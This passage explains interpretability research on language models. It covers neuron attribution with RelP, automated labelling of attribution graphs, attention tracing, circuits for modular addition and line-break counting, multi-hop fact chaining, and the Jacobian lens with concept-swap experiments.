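A cross-layer transcoder is expensive to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Arora and colleagues avoid this cost, and the reconstruction errors, by using the model's own neurons as nodes. They score each neuron by

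$$\text{attribution} = a \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient for every neuron at once.

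A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an activation, but tracing a step requires knowing what the whole activation contributed. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 1 feeds directly into a Swish function, and the result is the logit. Swish turns 1 into 0.73 and 0 into 0, so the neuron contributed 0.73. The gradient at 1 is 0.93, which overstates that contribution because the curve is steeper at 1 than it is on average between 0 and 1.

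Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, raises the activation from a baseline to its real value in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. With enough steps, this gives 0.73. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which takes ten backward passes. The method can still be noisy in deep networks.

They got better results with RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP treats Swish as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input, and holds that factor at its value in the original run. In this example the factor is 0.73, so the attribution is 1 × 0.73. RelP also freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors, much as Ameisen and colleagues do, but it changes only the backward pass, so the model's output doesn't change.

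Gated neurons need another rule because they multiply two numbers. If the gate's output is 2 and the up term is 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the gate and 3 × 2 = 6 for the up term, a total of 12, which is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so the gate and the up term each get 3 and the total is 6.

Arora and colleagues tested this on how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, using four kinds of sentence. With RelP, they found a circuit of about 200 neurons that scored almost perfectly on faithfulness and completeness. Circuits found with Integrated Gradients needed more neurons to score as well. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron, although each one mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead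 made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and with RelP they were as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

A list of 200 neurons doesn't show how one step leads to the next, so they also scored the connections between neurons. The score of each connection, or edge, is the source neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the target in the linearised model. The best version counted only direct effects, not those that pass through other neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed 10% of the candidate edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. That is still on the order of 100,000 edges to explain a choice between "is" and "are", far too many for a person to read.

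### Dallas in Llama

Arora and colleagues then traced 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons, which already had automatically written descriptions. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

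These groups match those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the model and the kind of unit are different. However, the researchers knew the earlier result and chose fewer than one in ten of the neurons, which weakens the match as evidence. Some neurons also fit their labels loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as promoting words that end in "un".

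Steering is a better test. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, and the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers do not explain why steering "state" left the answer unchanged. Perhaps "Dallas" and "capital" already determine the answer, or perhaps the important neurons were among the 234 they left out.

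One neuron in the "say a capital" group is described as responding to the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. By changing only this neuron's activation, the researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. For example, the model answered "Texas" instead of taking the last step to "Austin".

### Labelling without a person

The expert spends most of their time sorting and naming the nodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system that describes each neuron by two lists. One records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each word of the prompt, and the other records how much the neuron adds to each likely answer. The system groups neurons if both of their lists are similar.

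ADAG compares neurons by which words they respond to and how they affect the answers. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If two neurons respond to mostly the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but affect the answers differently (0.1), an ordinary average gives 0.5 and the harmonic mean gives 0.18. ADAG therefore rarely groups neurons that make "Austin" more likely with neurons that make it less likely.

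A language model then writes candidate descriptions of each group, and another model predicts the lists from each description alone. ADAG keeps the description that predicts best. On the hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, its descriptions of what activates a group predicted about as well as an expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Its descriptions of a group's effect on the answer predicted better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

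ADAG then did every step of the analysis for the capitals questions except choosing the number of groups, which the researchers set at 64. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City". Removing a group that promotes capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. These effects fit the labels. Still, "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, and removing most of the other groups changed little. The information about Texas may be spread over several groups, or other parts may take over when one is missing.

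A simpler approach is to have a language model sort the features by their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this with GPT-5 mini and graphs of transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small model. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It missed the features for that step in two of the other three graphs, and the third graph had none.

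GPT-5 mini was also given the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have inferred from these alone that Texas was the missing step. The evidence that the groups are real comes from steering. Suppressing the group for the intermediate step lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group's activations raised that probability, including on questions the model had originally got wrong.

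The sorting costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had labelled. A language model wrote a description of each group based on the descriptions of its features. Given only this description, a language model picked out text that activated the group and was right about 82% of the time, whether people or GPT-5 mini had done the grouping, compared with 50% for guessing. But the sorting ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, so it can find a "Texas" group without showing that "Texas" comes between "Dallas" and "Austin". On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture steps researchers already knew about.

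In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo instead group features by fixed rules, based on how the features respond to short test prompts about the relevant concepts. They checked the labels with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the groups had the predicted effects in all four factual domains they tried. Tan, Kabir and colleagues, in *Circuit Oracle*, have AI agents follow the edges of a graph to answer questions about it, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. On three tasks, the agents matched or outperformed methods that do not use the graph.

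When labelling takes little effort, researchers can look through many prompts instead of picking a few. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model choose the ten most promising. They found two of these interesting. In one, the prompt ended with "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active before the model continued with "Fork", though the prompt had not mentioned water. When they let the model keep writing, it named the Flathead River.

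### Explaining where the heads attend

Automated labelling speeds up the reading of a graph, but it cannot supply the reasons for attention that the graph leaves out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added these to Anthropic's graphs four months after the original method. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that receives information, called the query, and the vector at the position it comes from, called the key. Writing both vectors as sums of features gives

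$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i \, g_j \, c_{ij} + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of features at the query and the key, and $c_{ij}$ is a fixed number for each pair. If one feature has an activation of 2 at the query, another has 3 at the key, and their number is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. With 200 active features at each position there are 40,000 pairs, so they depend on a few being much larger than the rest.

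Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore place a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. But this method loses the transcoders' linear account of the MLP layers, which makes those parts of the graph less dependable.

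On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method fills in the missing steps. Some heads first carry "Aunt" to the word after it, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles, and so copy "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated when fewer were changed. When they froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

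For the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to an option marked by "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on "B" and adding them to another option changed the model's answer to that option. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured part of the computation.

In another case, the method found different steps from the expected ones. Kamath and colleagues examined how Claude answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they clash, and both lead to features for correct or incorrect statements. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Claude recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the word in the question,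 so someone looking only for those obvious steps would have missed what the heads do.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has built attention into the replacement model by adding sparse attention features to the usual transcoders. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, describes the method. Users can trace prompts in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and see which pairs of features caused an attention feature to link one position to another. Neuronpedia has also redrawn the Dallas graph with attention features included. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few readable parts, such as one for categories of meaning.

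A high score does not fully explain why a head attended to a word, because the softmax makes the attention to each word depend on the scores at all positions. "Sally" may get most of the attention because its own score is high or because something lowered the scores of the other words. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the other words' scores, but a person has to look through them to find out which happened.

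## Which reasoning steps have been found inside networks?

Modular addition is probably the most completely understood computation in any transformer. It works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again after the highest number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons to add this way using the numbers 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the rest right. It could not have done that from memory, so the researchers looked in its weights for the method it had learned.

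### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. Picture a dial with one hand that turns by the same amount whenever the number goes up by 1. For a number $a$ the angle is $w_k a$, with

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is the number of full turns the hand makes between 0 and 113. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because 120 and 7 leave the hand in the same place.

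The vectors for the input numbers hold the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine them through an identity from school trigonometry. If $A$ and $B$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, then

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

A matching identity gives the sine. The network now has the angle for $a+b$, which is its intermediate step. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a logit of roughly

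$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

One dial would not be enough to clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. For 100 + 20, a dial with $k = 14$ gives the right answer, 7, a score of 1, but it also gives 15 a score of 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn bring the hand almost back to where it was. The network uses five dials, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, their scores add up to 5 for the answer 7 but only about 1.4 for 15.

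Nanda and colleagues found the angle of the sum in the MLP layer. Along each direction that the output uses, a single sine or cosine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation. Most of the neurons worked with only one frequency each. Removing the five frequencies left the network guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the real logits with the formula also lowered the loss, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out was making predictions worse overall. No circuit in a language model has come close to this standard.

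Other networks need not add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms. Modular multiplication looked much messier for years, with every frequency apparently in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the mathematical transform that researchers had applied, and shows that the network's steps are readable in different coordinates. On a clock of 7 numbers, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, which is 5 on this clock. The network turns multiplication into addition in much the same way.

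### A rough sum and a last digit

In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate supplies the tens digit and only has to be right to within about five. The graph shows no step that carries a 1, although the model, when asked, produces an explanation that includes one.

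The researchers identified the features by running the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotting when each feature was active. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text with no plus sign, including lists of academic references. In one list, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding, because a feature that only recognised arithmetic problems would not have been active in a list of references.

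A sum can also be an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the model outputs 27. The features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but when the context shows that a multiplication follows, they also feed into features that use the 9 to reach 27.

### A rhyme before the line, a disease before the symptom

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes for a line of verse before writing it. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Given a first line that ends with "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before this second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", earlier in the line than the rhyme itself.

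Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit" instead. The researchers also tried to steer the ending towards "green" by intervening at each token in turn, and this worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. One line about a peaceful night became a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit". However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the model improvised or the transcoder missed the plan.

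In the medical case, the prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asks which other symptom to check for. Claude answers "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never names the disease, but features for it are active. These features get most of their input from the pregnancy, then from the blood pressure, and they activate features for further symptoms. Weaker features represent gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model asked about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The new answer therefore came from the second diagnosis in the graph, which is more informative than a general decline in the model's answers would have been.

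These are textbook symptoms, but a fourth medical example was less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model produced a question about chest pain. The graph included heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, but hardly any of the listed symptoms contributed to acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

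### Counting characters without seeing them

Much old text on the internet has lines of fixed width. To predict where such a line will break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the number that fit, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because tokens arrive as code numbers without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In their main example, lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

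The researchers first tried probes and patching, which did not reveal how the model stores the count. A probe that read the count along a single direction was accurate ($R^2$ of 0.985), but the model does not store the count that way. They found a clue in feature dictionaries, where ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. As the line grows, one feature fades while the next rises. Together, the features trace a curve through about six dimensions of the residual stream. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart, and a separate dimension for each count would take up too much of the residual stream.

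The curve also lets an attention head compare the count with the line width by rotation, much as in modular addition. Suppose each character moves a hand by 2 degrees, so that a width of 50 points to 100 degrees. If the head first turns the count by 10 degrees, the two match exactly at 45 characters, so the head attends to the last line break when five characters are left. If count and width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer without marking any particular point.

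On a plain circle, a count of 40 would match almost as well as 45, but the extra bends in the model's curve make the match sharper. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several of these heads, each with a different offset. In later layers, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

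Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the representation of the count with the average representation for a different count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used their account to design an illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the few with a larger effect were also mostly code symbols.

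Several heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short words. The researchers did not find out how the model arrives at a single line width when the earlier lines differ slightly in length, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several open models, though usually in somewhat later layers. It relied on probes and did not test whether the models use the curves. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of the line breaks, while a Pythia model about a quarter of its size predicted 64%, so size alone did not determine which models could do the task. The neat geometry may not extend far beyond this task. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language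 Models*, looked for it in four other tasks, including tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found clean curves where the token itself reveals the value, and higher-dimensional or incoherent patterns where the model has to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning.

### Does Texas come before Austin?

The Dallas graphs suggest that a network works through a chain of facts layer by layer, with Texas in earlier layers and Austin in later ones. Small networks trained to follow such chains do work this way. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations, and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models learned chains of up to four facts and could answer combinations they had never seen. For the four-fact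 chains, the researchers replaced activations with those from questions that differed at one step. Changing the first step had the most effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later steps in deeper layers.

Learning to chain two facts took 20,000 training questions. Chaining three facts took ten times that number and chaining four took a hundred times that number, mainly because each extra step multiplies the possible combinations of relations by 20. When the shorter chains were taught first, four-fact chains needed five times as many questions as two-fact chains, instead of a hundred times as many.

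In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary pretrained models keep to the same order. They used Patchscopes, a method that has the model put its own activations into words. They took the vector at one layer and token of the question and inserted it into a second prompt, in place of an "x" at the end of a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then wrote about Texas, the vector presumably represented Texas. Using real-world questions that the model had answered correctly, they recorded the first layer at which this worked for each fact in the chain. They looked for the first intermediate result at the subject of the question, such as "Dallas", and for the final answer at the last token.

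| Facts in the chain | First intermediate result appears (average layer) | Final answer appears (average layer) | Questions where the answer appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

These results are for Llama 3 8B. When a question requires four facts, the answer becomes readable, on average, before the first step towards it, which should be impossible if each step depends on the previous one. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant one.

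The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the table suggests. In GPT-J, the older of the two models the researchers tested, the average order was the expected one for all three lengths. Patchscopes also produces a lot of noise in early layers, often the names of well-known countries and cities, which can match an answer by chance. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the gap for four facts in Llama fell from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

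An answer that is readable early may also have little effect on the model's final answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with ones from a run in which they had scrambled the subject. In GPT-J, doing this to the last tokens in early layers hurt the answer more than doing it at the subject. In Llama, where the inversion is clearest, it hurt much less. The early answer in Llama looks more like a guess from the wording of the question that exists alongside the chain, as the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" does in Claude. Such guesses mean that a strict sequence can't fully explain how the model answers, though the sequence may still be present.

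### Seven sentences that defeat an 8-billion-parameter model

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested chains where guessing from association cannot help. The prompt gives the birth years of three people with random names. It then introduces three more people, giving for each only the name of someone in the first group who shares their birth year. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. A random choice among the years is right a third of the time.

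Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all on a trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers, and others used recurrence in place of attention. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, every model scored within five percentage points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. That lead mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

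This task requires different work from the network than getting from Dallas to Austin, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. Dallas and Texas appear together very often in training data, so a model's MLP layers can add "Texas" at the word "Dallas" without searching for anything. The birth years appear only in the prompt, so attention has to find the right pair of names and then use the result in a second search. Ordinary text may rarely train a model to do that. The random names also remove any shortcut like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin".

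Models also often fail to combine facts they have stored. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B had stored every separate fact a question required, it answered 59% of questions correctly if there were two facts to combine and 41% if there were three or four. Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, correctly answered only 46% of the two-fact questions described earlier, though some of those may have required facts it had not stored. The Dallas graph shows that a model can take the two steps, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

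Allen-Zhu tested the models right after pretraining and expects that larger models may well learn the birth-year task. Yao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since even a very small transformer learned to chain facts once its training data contained enough examples. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-step questions to the training data early.

### Short prompts and known answers

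Apart from the couplets, all these cases have a right answer that the researchers knew beforehand, and the chains are at most about four steps long. Most of the prompts are a few sentences long or shorter. The choice of cases depends partly on the tools. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample, shaped by what their method can show, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that a model does consistently well because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer.

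In 2026, Patel and colleagues went a little further by searching through Wikipedia snippets without deciding in advance which step to look for.

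## Can hidden steps be read directly as words?

Patel and colleagues could search ordinary text for hidden steps because every feature in their graphs already had a description. This requires training a dictionary and then describing its entries one by one. But a language model's vocabulary can also serve as a dictionary. A lens scores every token in the vocabulary using a vector from the middle of the network instead of the final one, which gives a ranked list of words. If "Texas" appeared near the top of the list halfway through the Dallas prompt, a researcher would see it without having to look for it specifically.

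### Three lenses

The logit lens is the simplest. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last steps straight to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where norm is the usual rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever stood for "Texas" may still be there at the end. But the lens assumes that the model represents Texas in the same direction at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, compares lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbers the model's layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model has to think of Mars in order to answer "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

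The tuned lens is meant to correct for changes between layers. It multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix and adds a constant before applying the unembedding. Training fits the matrix and constant separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is the wrong goal for finding intermediate steps, because any early sign of the answer helps the lens match the final prediction. On the Mars prompt, the top word is therefore "red" from layer 38 onwards. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens only because of the constant, which is the same for every input.

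The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures cause instead of correlation. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. This changes the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final vector changes for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

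$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\, t,\, t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The average covers all starting positions $t$, the same and all later positions $t'$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The list of words then comes from

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one layer short of the end, since including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

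Averaging over prompts removes the effects a concept has only in a particular context and leaves its general tendency to make the model say a word. Later positions matter because models often work something out before they need it. Neel Nanda, who also led the work on modular addition, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published alongside the paper. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, the model recalls basketball at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word but may well come up soon.

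Nanda also explains why a derivative is less likely than a trained prediction to skip ahead. Suppose a number $s$ in the middle of a network is 1 if the model has worked out "Texas" and 0 if it has not. Later layers add $s$ to the logit for "Texas", and they add 2 to the logit for "Austin" whenever $s$ is above 0.5. A tuned lens learns that $s = 1$ goes with 1 for "Texas" and 2 for "Austin", so it ranks "Austin" first, although the layer contains only "Texas". If $s$ rises from 1 to 1.01, the logit for "Texas" rises by 0.01, but the logit for "Austin" does not change, because $s$ was already above the threshold. The derivatives are 1 for "Texas" and 0 for "Austin", so the J-lens shows "Texas". Real layers seldom switch this sharply, and the average may still include some of the answer.

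On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. It beat the logit lens only modestly on questions that chain two facts. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two of the sets. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but this is not a drawback because its purpose is to find what comes before the answer.

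### Spiders, ants and the coordinate swap

A word on the list could still be something that the model computes and never uses. To test this, the researchers exchange one concept for another inside the network. The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, its J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$, and let $c$ be the pair of coordinates that says how much of each the activation $h$ contains. The swap is

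$$c = V^{+} h \qquad\qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the best-fitting coordinates even when the two directions overlap, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates. If an activation has 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterwards. Everything at right angles to both directions stays as it was.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to "6". This is stronger evidence than an answer of "ant" would be. The lens finds directions that make the model more likely to output a given word, so adding the "ant" direction should promote "ant" almost by construction. That direction isn't constructed to promote "6", so some later part of the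 network has to look up the number of legs.

Swaps also worked on steps other than facts. Given a first line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. When the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

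Across 50 questions that chain two facts, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the direction for "ant" a little of "6", it would change the answer directly, without a second step, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

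### A small part with most of the effect

The J-space is the part of the residual stream that a few J-lens vectors can describe. The number of vectors must be limited because there are more tokens than dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. An activation is in the J-space only if it is a sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. The researchers usually set $k$ no higher than 25. For any other activation, the J-space component is the closest such sum, and the difference is the remainder.

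For a more demanding test, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they repeated the swaps with each part on 90 questions.

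| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small component works as well as the J-lens vectors. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. Changing the remainder apparently makes later layers write the new concept into the J-space, and the answer changes when the researchers allow this. But more than a third of the swaps failed with either method, so on many questions the model must use a version of the concept that differs from what the lens finds, or the swap must be too weak.

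### 21, then 42, then 49

The J-lens shows the steps of arithmetic in Opus 4.5 in a clearer order than Liu and colleagues found for chains of facts in Llama 3 8B, where the answer often became readable first. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the values 21, 42 and 49 are all absent in the first third of the network. They then rise together in the lens's ranking, but 21 reaches the top first, at around layer 71, and 42 follows about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reaches the top only in the last few layers.

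To check this without the lens, the researchers replaced each value using average activations from other sums. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 only around layer 79, and changing 49 only near the end. This is good evidence that the steps happen in that order, at least on this sum.

They also drew an attribution graph for the sum in Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens vectors as the nodes. It contains a step that readers of the prompt might not expect, "doubled", which feeds into 42. The model seems to combine "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" made the model answer 70, which is 3 × 21 + 7. The effect of inserting 63 depended on which step it replaced. Putting it in place of 42 also gave 70, while putting it in place of 21 gave 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

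The graph shows 21, the result of the first addition, but not how the model gets it from 4 and 17, and swapping either of those numbers had almost no effect. Most of the influence on the answer in these graphs passes through the unnamed remainder. Nanda's commentary makes the general point that the J-lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the network computes them.

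Some of the steps appear while the model is writing unrelated text. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones.

### One concept, several uses

In the Dallas example, a single later step uses "Texas". A shared representation would be more useful if many different steps could use it. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Here, the relevant question is whether one J-lens vector can serve several computations.

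In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the model prompts about France and made the same swap of "France" for "China" in each. The model then named China's capital, language and continent. The paper takes this as evidence that the different kinds of question all draw on a single representation of the country, since editing one of several copies would have left most of the answers unchanged.

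Swaps worked much less often for concepts other than countries. Across four categories with four kinds of question each, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Of the 76 successes, 42 came from the 48 trials with countries and none from those with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the vectors for the number words. The broad claim that concepts in the J-space are available to many computations is therefore well supported for countries but much less so for other concepts.

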